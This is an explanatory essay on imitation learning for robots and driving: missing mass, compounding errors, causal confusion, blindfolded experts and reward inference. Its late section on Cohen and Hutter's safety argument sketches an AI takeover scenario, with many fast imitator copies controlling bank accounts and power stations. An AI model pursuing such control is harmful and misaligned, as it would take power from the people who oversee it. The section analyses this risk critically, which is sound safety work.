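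New combinations of familiar parts are more promising, although the best evidence comes as much from broader training and instruction as from practice. In April 2026 the company introduced π0.7, a single model that it says performs as well as the separate RECAP models on laundry, espresso and boxes. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model also folded T-shirts on an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data, succeeding 80 per cent of the time.

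The same model had trouble loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports a success rate of 5 per cent without instructions and 95 per cent with human guidance. The robot could apparently manage the separate movements, but a person had to supply explicit knowledge of which ones to make and in what order. Engineers can train a further policy on such coaching sessions, so the robot may need less help next time.

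It is also unclear how new the task was. The company found only two episodes in its training data in which a robot closed an air fryer. But The Decoder points out that a public dataset the company used also shows a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a potato. The company concedes that its dataset is too large and varied for anyone to be sure which tasks are new.

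A robot can start practicing for a new kind of situation only after that situation has occurred. Amin and colleagues say their robots explore in a fairly simple way, through random variation in the policy's actions and interventions by operators. RECAP also collects a batch of attempts before it retrains the policy, so a robot cannot use it to learn from a mistake while still dealing with the consequences. The method with the smaller network can adjust after every attempt, and the company thinks this method could eventually run while a robot is working. Customers still have to provide data for their own tasks. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) invited developers to upload recordings and adapt the company's latest models to their own machines.

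When a café buys a coffee machine with an unfamiliar lock, a few hours of practice might be enough to learn how to work it, if someone is there to reset the machine and say which attempts worked. But a driver who finds an empty robotaxi blocking her lane has to get past it on her first try, with traffic behind her.

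## How often a rare situation appears in the demonstrations

When a cloned policy first encounters an empty robotaxi, it can rely only on its demonstrations, which may not include any robotaxis. Arithmetic can partly show how much additional demonstrations would help, and theorists have proved several results about the rest.

### What 10,000 demonstrations leave out

Suppose that 0.03 per cent of demonstrations contain an unusual situation, which is roughly the share Xu and colleagues ended up with when they searched driving logs. Suppose also that there are 100 kinds of unusual situation, all equally likely, and that no demonstration contains more than one. The chance that a given demonstration shows a given kind, such as an officer waving traffic through a red light, is then

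$$p = \frac{0.0003}{100} = 0.000003$$

or three in a million. The chance that it doesn't show that kind is 1 − p. If the demonstrations are independent, the chance that none of 10,000 shows it is

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.03} \approx 0.97$$

The same is true of every kind, so on average about 97 of the 100 never appear. This fits the total count, since only about three of the 10,000 demonstrations are unusual, and three demonstrations can show at most three kinds.

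Adding demonstrations reduces the number of unseen kinds only slowly. With about 1.5 million demonstrations, one of the 100 kinds is still expected to be missing, and each kind appears only four or five times on average. If there were 10,000 kinds instead, the same number of demonstrations would miss about 96 per cent of them.

Real archives of the same size probably cover fewer kinds of unusual situation. Equal likelihood is the best case, because when some kinds are more common, they account for more of the unusual demonstrations and the rest take longer to appear. Real recordings also aren't independent, since twenty clips from one car on one afternoon may all show the same roadworks.

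### Missing mass

Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of everything that a dataset doesn't contain. If kind i has probability p_i and appears n_i times in the data, the missing mass is

$$M = \sum_{i\,:\,n_i = 0} p_i$$

In the example, there is about a 0.029 per cent chance (97 × 0.000003) that the next situation the policy meets will be of a kind it has never seen. This chance is tiny even though 97 per cent of the unusual kinds are missing from the demonstrations.

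Nobody can calculate the missing mass of a real archive directly, because that would take the probabilities of things nobody has recorded. But there is a simple way to estimate it. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once, N₁, by the number of observations, N:

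$$M \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

This works because each demonstration can be treated as a new case for a policy trained on the others. If its kind appears nowhere else in the archive, that policy would never have seen that kind. The share of such demonstrations is N₁/N. In the example, about three kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent, which is very close to the true figure.

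An engineer could use the estimate to decide whether to keep collecting data, but someone has to decide which situations count as the same kind. If an officer in the rain is a different kind from an officer in sunshine, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will go up. The method also works only while the world stays as it was when the recordings were made. Logs from before driverless taxis existed would have given a low missing mass for city streets, even though cars with nobody in them would later block lanes.

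### How one mistake leads to more

Missing mass gives the chance of meeting something unfamiliar. How much that costs depends on what happens afterwards.

Consider a task of 100 steps and a policy that makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it loses that step and every later one. With T for the number of steps and ε for the error rate, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs T − t + 1 steps. The average loss is

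$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\approx\; \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \;\approx\; 5 \text{ steps}$$

A policy that recovers immediately loses only the steps on which it makes a mistake, or Tε = 0.1 steps. If the task is twice as long, this loss doubles to 0.2 steps, while the loss of the policy that never recovers rises from about 5 steps to about 19.

An average of 5 steps also describes individual runs poorly, because about 90 per cent of runs contain no mistake and the others lose about half the task.

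Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on this kind of loss. Let J be the total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let π* be the expert's policy. If a cloned policy π differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

For the 100-step task the limit is 10 steps, about twice the loss just calculated. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the length. The error rate engineers usually measure, on demonstrations held back from training, can therefore be a poor guide to how a policy will perform. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the gap between this error rate and the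 policy's performance as often dramatic and a recurring problem in self-driving.

Ross and colleagues also proved a limit that grows only in proportion to the length:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\epsilon$$

Here ε is the policy's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. DAgger keeps ε low by having an expert label those situations. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a car drifts towards the kerb and a good driver could correct it in two steps, u is about 2 and the limit is 0.2 steps. If the car has gone into a canal, no driver can save the rest of the journey, so u is close to 100 and the limit is back to 10 steps.

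### Why asking the expert may not help

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that, without further assumptions, even a more sophisticated method than cloning cannot avoid the quadratic growth.

They study tasks with a fixed list of possible situations, or states, in which knowing the right action in one state gives no clue to the right action in another. Write |S| for the number of states. A cloned policy copies the expert exactly in every state it has seen, provided the expert always does the same thing there, so it can go wrong only in states it hasn't seen. The missing mass at any step is on average no more than about |S|/N after N demonstrations. Putting that in place of ε in Ross and Bagnell's limit gives a loss of at most about

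$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

The harder part of the proof shows that, apart from a constant factor, no other method can guarantee a smaller loss. Rajaraman and colleagues construct a world in which most states each come up with probability 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of demonstrations. Much more common states would nearly all be in the data, and much rarer ones would hardly ever matter. At this probability, N demonstrations miss a given state a little over a third of the time, and the learner can only guess what to do in a state it has never seen. In any state, the expert's action leads to another state drawn at random, while any other action leads to a dead end, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the run.

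The result holds even if the learner can make N practice runs and ask the expert what to do at every step. The learner can't ask about a state until it reaches it, and if it takes a different action from the expert's, it ends up in the dead end, where there is nothing more to learn. Its best plan is to follow the expert's actions, which gives it the same information as N ordinary demonstrations. This is consistent with the linear limit because one wrong action in this world can ruin the whole run, so u is close to T.

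A learner that knows how the world responds to its actions can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method for this case whose loss grows at most as T^(3/2). It copies the expert wherever it can, and in unseen states it chooses actions that make its runs resemble a second batch of demonstrations. Approximate knowledge of this kind is realistic for a car's movements, since engineers understand braking and steering well, but much less so for the movements of a crowd around the car.

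Roads also differ from this world in that what a learner picks up in one situation can help in similar ones. An officer in a yellow jacket and an officer in a blue one would be unrelated entries on a list of states, but a driver who can deal with one can deal with the other.

### When longer tasks need not cost more

In practice, engineers use one network for every step of a task and train it with the logarithmic loss in the cloning formula. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under certain conditions, cloning of this sort escapes the quadratic growth. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy π̂ satisfies

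$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

J is now the total reward of a run instead of its cost, and R is the largest possible total reward. |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof compares a run by the expert with a run by the policy from the same starting point. The runs are identical until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever run one follows. It is therefore enough to study the expert's runs, which are the ones in the data. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, and training with the logarithmic loss limits the share of such runs.

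Mistakes can still compound, and the earlier arithmetic is correct if the policy errs at the assumed fixed rate of 0.001 a step. But when one network handles every step, a longer demonstration also gives it more examples to learn from, which can lower its error rate and offset the extra opportunities to make mistakes.

The result requires the expert's own policy to be among those that training can choose, and neither the total reward nor the set of policies can grow with the length of the task. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the loss can grow in proportion to the length. If each step had its own separate policy, log|Π| would be proportional to T and the quadratic growth could return. Rajaraman and colleagues analysed this last case, so the two results are consistent.

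Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated stick figure learning to walk and on the Atari game Beamrider. The imitator did not fall further behind the expert in either test as the task got longer. In a third test, the imitator had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and it did get worse as the strings got longer. The researchers attribute this to longer strings needing a more complicated expert, and so a larger set of policies.

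These experts were neural networks, and each imitator had the same design as its expert, so the first assumption was guaranteed to hold. It may well fail for people. If a driver goes because of a glance too slight for the camera to pick up, no policy that relies on the camera can match her. People are also inconsistent, and the same driver at the same junction sometimes waits and sometimes goes. For an expert like that, Foster and colleagues could prove only that the loss falls with the square root of the number of demonstrations. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with the square of the task's length.

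They also found that an expert who answers questions can help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but the correction for a wrong one is simple. Cloning needs many demonstrations to get the first action right, while DAgger needs only a few runs to learn the correction. Similarly, the espresso robot might find it much easier to learn to put a crooked portafilter down and pick it up again than to learn never to grip it crookedly.

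### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A language model can match a writer's choice of token exactly because it chooses from a fixed list, but a cloned policy will practically never match an expert's steering angle exactly because the angle can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this undermines guarantees based on counting mistakes. In one simple example, a learner with N examples can get within about 1/N of the right value without ever matching it exactly. Every action then counts as a mistake, so the error rate ε is 1 and a limit of T²ε is useless.

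With continuous actions, the important thing is whether small errors die away or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues look at systems that seem safe in this respect, because the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially fast, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. They prove that some tasks of this type are nevertheless treacherous. The loss when the policy runs is at least a constant times

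$$1.05^{T} \times (\text{error on the demonstrations})$$

until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two possible worlds that look the same in the demonstrations. They are like two cars that respond differently to a correction the experts seldom had to make. Each expert's way of steering keeps her own car steady but would make the other car swerve more and more. Letting go of the wheel would be safe in either car, but it wouldn't imitate the experts. Any policy close enough to the experts' will fail in at least one of the cars.

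This applies to every method that learns from demonstrations alone, including methods that also use recorded rewards, as long as the resulting policy is simple. A simple policy responds smoothly to the current situation, has no memory, and either has no randomness or adds the same amount in every situation. Many robots now use more complicated policies. Some use action chunking, which means carrying out several actions in a row before observing again. Others use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action. In the researchers' simulation of one of their difficult systems, ordinary cloning drifted far off course. A diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Applying no control gave larger errors at first but smaller errors by the end than any learned policy.

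Even with ordinary cloning, small errors no longer grow in this way if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path and her control keeps the system steady. A driver who wanders a little and corrects herself may therefore be a better teacher than one who never leaves the centre of the lane. Without such variety, error growth can be even worse in a system that is unstable when left alone, such as a bicycle with nobody steering. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case for such systems, no method can avoid exponential error growth by learning from demonstrations alone.

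These are worst cases. The stick figure in Foster and colleagues' experiment also moved its joints by continuous amounts, but its losses did not grow with the length of the task.

### A good average with every rare case wrong

A more serious gap in the guarantees for cloning is that a policy can meet them and still fail in every unusual situation. This is because they limit the average loss over runs that start as the expert's did, with unusual situations as rare as they were in the demonstrations.

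A policy that copies the expert perfectly in ordinary runs but always fails in the 0.03 per cent that are unusual would score about 99.97 per cent on a test set drawn at random from the same source. A fleet of cars using it would fail about 300 times in a million journeys.

Foster and colleagues' formula is far too loose to rule this policy out. With a million candidate policies, 95 per cent confidence and a maximum reward of 1, it guarantees a loss of no more than about 140/N for N demonstrations. With 10,000 demonstrations this limit is 1.4 per cent, nearly 50 times the loss from failing in every unusual run. Bringing it below three in a million, the probability of one particular kind of unusual situation, would take about 47 million demonstrations. A neural network can also represent far more than a million policies. The trained policy may do much better than its guarantee, but the theorem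 gives no reason to expect that in the rare cases.

Engineers can partly address this problem by testing unusual situations separately, so that ordinary driving doesn't dominate the result, and by giving rare demonstrations more weight in training. If each of the three unusual demonstrations counted a thousand times, training would strongly favor a policy that handles those three correctly. But the other 97 kinds of unusual situation have no demonstrations to weight, so the policy has to rely on what it learned from other situations.

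### What common cases can teach about rare ones

A policy may correctly handle a kind of situation that never appears in the data. Most drivers would stop for an officer on horseback, even though they have never been stopped by one.

Suppose each of the 100 unusual kinds combines one of ten sorts of people who might direct traffic (police officers, firefighters, road workers and so on) with one of ten instructions they might give. An archive of 100,000 demonstrations would contain about 30 unusual ones, covering only about 26 of the 100 combinations. But on average it would include between nine and ten of the sorts of people, and as many of the instructions. A learner that could recognise people and instructions separately could handle about 90 of the combinations, including more than 60 that it had never seen. It could do better if it had also learned some of the parts from ordinary traffic,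 where people often wave at one another.

This works only if the parts keep their meaning when combined. An officer's wave overrides a red light, but a learner that interpreted the wave separately from who was waving would wrongly drive through the light for a passer-by too.

Strong assumptions about the form of the rule can have the same effect as extra data. For instance, engineers who start from Polanyi's formula for the bicycle need only a few ordinary rides to find its one constant. Starting there makes the set of candidate policies in Foster and colleagues' formula very small. But somebody has to know the form of the rule in advance, and nobody does for a skill like reading an officer's gestures.

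Resemblance to common cases can also mislead. A red light where an officer is waving cars through looks almost exactly like an ordinary red light, but the right action is to go. Training on 999 ordinary red lights will push the policy towards stopping. It would do better if the two cases looked less alike, or if it had learned much more clearly which difference matters.

A larger archive helps most when it supplies parts that the learner can reuse, while more examples of ordinary red lights help very little. Rajaraman and colleagues note that when the expert always acts the same way in each state, every policy that copies her in the recorded states fits the data equally well, whatever it would do in other states. If the demonstrations never include a traffic officer, policies that differ only in whether they would obey one have the same loss.

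## Whether the learner picks up the right rule from what it sees

Ann and Ben drive through the same junction every morning. Ann obeys the traffic lights. Ben tries not to hit anything, and has noticed that the cross traffic stops when his light is green. Both stop at red and go at green, so logs of their driving look the same. Then a power cut turns the lights off. Ann waits at the line for a green light. Ben slows down, looks both ways and crosses when he sees a gap.

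A policy trained on either log could learn either rule. Philosophers would say the logs underdetermine the driver's rule, because they fit both rules equally well. Another ten million mornings with working lights would not show which rule the driver follows, but one morning when a van ran the red light might, because Ben would brake for the van and Ann might not. Missing mass measures how often a learner will meet something unfamiliar, but not which rule it will then apply.

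Which rule the network learns depends partly on which is easier to learn. A traffic light is easy to detect because it is a bright disc in a predictable place, while judging a gap requires estimating the speeds of several cars. If the network learns to follow the light first, and the light predicts nearly every action in the log, very little error remains to push the network towards Ben's rule.

### Braking because the brake light is on

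The learner can also settle on a rule that no driver follows. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on its view of the road, and drives better.

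The bad rule can score well on recorded driving, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, and a log of 10,000 pictures contains 20 spells of braking that last three seconds each. The light in each picture shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in the first picture of each spell, when the light is still off, and in the first picture after it, when the light is still on. That makes 40 mistakes, so the rule is 99.6 per cent accurate, and it would do about as well on a new log of the same driver. But when the policy is driving, nobody else presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

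Researchers call this causal confusion. A typical symptom is that a policy performs worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues produced it in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this network predicted new demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. A network given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one without it, but drove only a little over half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

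De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one network to act with any combination of its inputs hidden, then find which combination worked. In one version, they ran the candidate policies and compared the rewards, which closed most of the gap within tens of attempts on two control tasks. In another, they asked the expert what to do in the situations where the candidates disagreed most. Both versions need information beyond the recordings, and they point out that passive observation alone is not generally enough to work out causes.

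Later papers describe several forms of this problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that repeat their previous action and calls this a widespread form of causal confusion. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls this the "latching problem", because the learner latches on to traces of its own past. *CIVIL* (2025) gives an example that doesn't involve the learner's past. If a cup always stands in the same place relative to a bowl, a robot can learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. The robot then succeeds in every training scene but fails when someone moves the bowl.

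Something similar could happen at the junction where an officer directs traffic. Most drivers the officer waves through are following another car, so a policy could predict nearly all their starts from the car ahead. It would then stay still when it was first in the queue, even when the officer waved it on.

Researchers have tried several ways to point the learner towards the right cause:

- Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the conditions in which a run starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that the expert really uses.
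- *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrator was looking.
- *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) has a robot policy learn which inputs matter as it trains. It did better than the same design without this step. But each image became 153,600 numbers, far too many for anyone to test every combination.

Gaze data may capture some tacit knowledge. A driver who can't explain how she knew an officer's wave was meant for her may still have looked at the officer's face. An eye tracker would record where she looked, but not what she saw in the officer's expression.

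*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) summarises a more general result, from 2022, about experts who can see things the learner can't. A policy with memory that also trains on the situations its own actions lead to can eventually match such an expert. A policy trained only on recordings tends to rely on misleading cues instead. This favours the view that imitation needs practice, at least when the recordings leave out something the expert was responding to.

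### Hiding the answer from the expert

Fluent experts make the right rule harder to find because they seldom have to work anything out during demonstrations. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) therefore hid some of the task information from their demonstrators in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*. The recordings still included the hidden information, so only the experts' behaviour changed.

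One of their tasks was to use a robot arm to put a peg into a hole of the same shape. An operator who can see the hole turns the peg to match and pushes it in. Her recordings are consistent with a general rule for lining up pegs, but also with a list of the right turns for the shapes she was given. If a mask hides the hole from her, she has to lower the peg, see whether it goes in, turn it a little and try again. Her recordings then show a way of searching that also works for other shapes.

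Zisselman and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse a cloned policy will do than the best policy for each task, averaged over new tasks. Leaving out constants, it is

$$RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{\text{expert}}+\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}+\sqrt{\frac{I\,|\mathcal{A}|\log(|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

Here m is the number of different tasks in the demonstrations, n is the number of demonstrations of each task, H is the number of steps in a run, and R is the largest possible total reward. |𝒜| is the number of possible actions, and |Π| is again the number of policies training can choose from. ℰ_expert is the loss from the expert acting imperfectly, and ℰ_train is the error left after training. I measures how much the expert's choices use information about which task she is doing. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

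I and m appear together as √(I/m), so cutting I to a quarter halves that term, as would four times as many tasks. More demonstrations of the same tasks reduce only the last term. A blindfold lowers I, but it may raise ℰ_expert if the expert can no longer do the task well. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a blindfold will help in practice.

The researchers tested the idea on two video games whose levels are generated by a program. In Maze, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. In Heist, the player also has to collect keys and open locks of matching colours. People played 200 training levels of each game, 20 times per level. Ordinary experts saw the whole level, while blindfolded experts saw only the area around their character. Both cloned policies came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the clone of the blindfolded experts kept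 improving as it trained, while the clone of the ordinary experts got slightly worse.

In a separate run with 100 maze levels and 2,000 demonstrations, the clone of the blindfolded experts scored 6.37 on new levels, and the clone of the ordinary experts scored 3.35. The blindfolded experts took longer routes, averaging about 52 steps instead of 29, so their clone had more data to learn from. But when the researchers gave the ordinary experts' clone more than twice as many demonstrations to make up for this, its score rose only to 3.65.

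The peg trial used a real robot and ten shapes. In one comparison, the researchers trained policies on only the square and the star, then tested them on the plus and the ellipse as well. They also tried adding random noise to the operator's pictures instead of masking the hole.

| What the operator saw | Operator's success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
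| Everything | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Severe noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

With the hole masked, the robot did as well on new shapes as on familiar ones. It also did better on the familiar shapes than the clone of the sighted operator. The researchers attribute this to changes in lighting and small errors in the robot's movements, which a policy able to search can correct. Severe noise left the operators with too little information, and their clone did badly too.

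A fluent expert's recordings can thus fail to show the skill a novice needs, which is how to find out what to do. A commuter shows very little of this skill on her usual route, but she would show more in a foreign city, where she would slow down at an odd junction, look for clues and edge forward. Developers might therefore learn more from a few hundred hours of driving by newcomers than from thousands of hours by locals, though Zisselman and colleagues did not test driving.

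They acknowledge that each domain may need its own blindfold. Their new tasks were also variations on familiar ones, and a wrong guess only wasted time, while one at a junction can cause a crash.

### When some tasks have only a few demonstrations

Many more rules fit a handful of demonstrations than fit a large set. To see how much this matters, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, trained a robot policy on ten simulated tasks. They used either an even set, with 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task, or an uneven set, with 46 of the most common task and only five of the rarest. Average success over the ten tasks fell from about 52 per cent with the even set to 26.5 per cent with the uneven one.

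The rarer tasks were affected most. Success at putting a bowl on a cabinet, which had eight demonstrations, fell from 52 per cent to zero, and success at putting a wine bottle on a rack, which had five, fell from 11 per cent to zero. Some of the decline came from having less data overall, since the uneven set had 154 demonstrations and the even one had 435. Success at even the most common task, which kept all 46 of its demonstrations, fell from 79 to 57 per cent, which suggests the policy had been learning part of that task from the others.

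The researchers then divided each attempt at the seven rarer tasks into reaching the object and what came after. The uneven set made the policy about four times as likely to fail to reach the object, but only about 1.6 times as likely to fail afterwards. They conclude that the policy mainly lost spatial reasoning, the ability to work out where the object is in relation to the arm. In the cabinet task it failed to reach the bowl 93 per cent of the time, although the uneven set had 93 demonstrations of picking up a bowl in other tasks. It may have learned where the bowls were in those scenes instead of how to find one.

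A standard remedy, showing the rare demonstrations more often during training, hardly helped. The best of three settings raised average success to 27.1 per cent, and the other two slightly reduced it. Repeating the same five demonstrations does not rule out any more wrong rules.

Adding new examples worked better. Zhu and colleagues took recordings of the arm reaching for an object in a common task, replaced the object with one from a rare task, and gave the result a label such as "approach the wine bottle". They also reworded the original instructions so that every task began with an approach. Average success rose to 36.1 per cent, recovering a little over a third of the loss caused by the uneven set. On a real robot with six tasks, it rose from 39.1 to 54.1 per cent. In the simulation, neither change alone helped much.

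The researchers had to notice that reaching is part of many tasks and supply that fact to the policy. In effect, they added explicit knowledge that the policy had failed to learn from the demonstrations.

Experts can sometimes state the rule. *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2025) uses a language model to turn an expert's written advice into the structure of a policy, and uses demonstrations only to set the policy's numerical values. In a simulated racing game, part of the advice was to steer less at high speed. An ordinary network trained on two demonstrations did not learn this and spun off the track, while the policy built from the advice stayed on. Combining advice and demonstrations in this way is sensible because a driver can say that she steers less at speed, but probably not by how much. Zhu, Oh and Simmons expect the method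 to be harder to use for more nuanced knowledge, such as how to move among people.

### Learning the goal instead of the actions

A policy that represented Ben's goal of getting to work without hitting anything could plan what to do when the lights failed. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover such a goal by looking for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. SAILOR learns a related kind of reward, which scores situations by how closely they resemble demonstrations.

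A common version assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q_R(s,a)}$$

Here Q_R(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, if R describes what the person wants. If Ben waits at a narrow gap 99 times out of 100, the value of waiting must exceed the value of going by ln 99, or about 4.6. The program searches for a reward that gives differences in value that fit all his recorded choices.

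A goal is often much shorter to describe than a policy, and can still apply when the surroundings change. But learning a goal is also open to causal confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports experiments in which robots learned rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of runs, and sometimes learned the wrong reward even from many comparisons.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a deeper difficulty. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which is how she turns wants into actions. Together these produce her policy:

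$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only Ben's policy π, what he does in each situation. Without an assumption about p, the way Ben chooses actions given his reward, any reward fits that behavior. His driving could be that of a man who wants to avoid collisions and is good at it, or of a man who wants to crash but consistently chooses the action least likely to cause one. Watching Ben in more situations does not help, because the ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly what he would do in every situation.

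Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Changing the careful driver into the incompetent crasher takes very little extra code, because the program only has to reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

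It may even favour absurd explanations, such as that Ben wants nothing and just acts as he does, or that he wants to perform exactly the actions he performs. Both are about as short as a description of his behaviour can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account will be longer, because it also has to describe his biases, such as how far he misjudges the speed of motorcycles.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone cannot supply. The formula above makes one such assumption, that better actions are more likely. This rules out the incompetent crasher, and they accept that current methods can work well on many well-defined problems. The assumption helps less with mistakes people make regularly. If Ann often speeds up at an amber light, she may care more about time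 than safety, or she may misjudge how long the light lasts. A car that has learned her goal and knows the timing exactly should speed up in the first case and stop in the second.

Someone who knew what Ben would do in every situation could copy him without knowing why, so the result does not rule out copying actions. But real logs leave out most unusual situations, and the purpose of inferring Ben's goal was to predict what he would do in those. People routinely work out one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation.

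### Positions that no human has occupied

Some researchers worry that a very capable AI system could take control of humanity and cause its extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans probably wouldn't. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A machine that did both would be imitating people very poorly, and Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitator to do it well.

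A broader version of this claim, that an imitator won't do what no human has done, is false for ordinary clones. No human driver completes a journey without braking, but a clone that has learned to brake only when its brake light is already on would never brake. Cohen and Hutter could fairly reply that such a clone isn't advanced. But it might score 99.6 per cent on a test of recorded driving, so a good score on recordings doesn't establish that a machine will imitate well when it acts.

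They consider a closer objection, which they credit to David Krueger. In some contexts people may act just as a perfect planner would, so a learner might mistake them for perfect planners and imitate a perfect planner instead. They grant that human and optimal actions could be indistinguishable in some contexts, but argue that a learner has to explain its whole dataset, and in most of it people are plainly not perfect planners. A model that treated people as human in most contexts and as perfect planners in a few would be needlessly complicated.

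This reply is good where the data contain evidence about how people behave in similar contexts, but weaker for a position no human has occupied. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an imitator at once, each working far faster than a person, with access to the same bank accounts and power stations. The fact that no human has seized control from that position is hardly evidence that one wouldn't, because no human has been in it, just as Ann had not faced a dead traffic light before the power cut.

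Cohen and Hutter's other premise, that few people would accept human extinction, carries over better because it concerns what people want, and human writing contains a great deal of evidence about that. A learner still has to extend that evidence to the new position, and more than one way of doing so could fit the same writing.

In reply to another objection, Cohen and Hutter point out that a person writing a story about an AI that takes over the world cannot write a plan that would really work, so an imitator of that writer wouldn't produce one either. A confused imitator is more likely to blunder, like the car that stops halfway across the junction, than to carry out a long and competent plan that nobody demonstrated. This makes the narrow claim about extinction plausible for a machine trained only to imitate, but it gives much less assurance about smaller harms, which a single blunder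 can cause. Cohen and Hutter also exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous, so their argument does not automatically cover a language model further trained by reinforcement learning.

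## What people draw on in unusual situations: instinct, experience and listed knowledge

Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that people share assumptions about one another that they did not learn by observation. Evolution is the most likely source. A machine trained by imitation did not evolve, so it can get what evolution gave the driver at the junction only from records of her driving or from the engineers who build it. How much the machine misses depends on what people use in unusual situations and how well it works for them.

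| | Instinct | Experience | Explicit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Evolution, over many generations | The person's own life, including practice and watching others | Other people's statements, or her own |
| Where it is held | The genome, which guides the wiring of the brain | Changes in the brain | Memory, handbooks, checklists |
| What triggers it | A cue, such as an object growing rapidly in view | Resemblance to something she has met before | Noticing that a rule applies |
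| Whether anyone can list it | Scientists can list some of it | Only in part | Yes |
| How it fails | The cue misleads, or dangers have changed since it evolved | A familiar look hides an important difference | The list omits the case, or there is no time to read it |

In practice, instinct and experience work together. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of a fruit-eating animal that might inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local fruit grows.

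### Responses, goals and biases

Some instincts are fixed responses to a cue. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions mice reacting to looming shapes and newly hatched turtles heading to sea. Fixed responses can also be elaborate. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and according to Zador, a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

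An animal can also inherit a goal through evolution but have to learn how to reach it. Probably nobody had to teach the driver to avoid pain, but she had to learn which pedal stops the car. A learning bias makes some lessons easier to learn than others.

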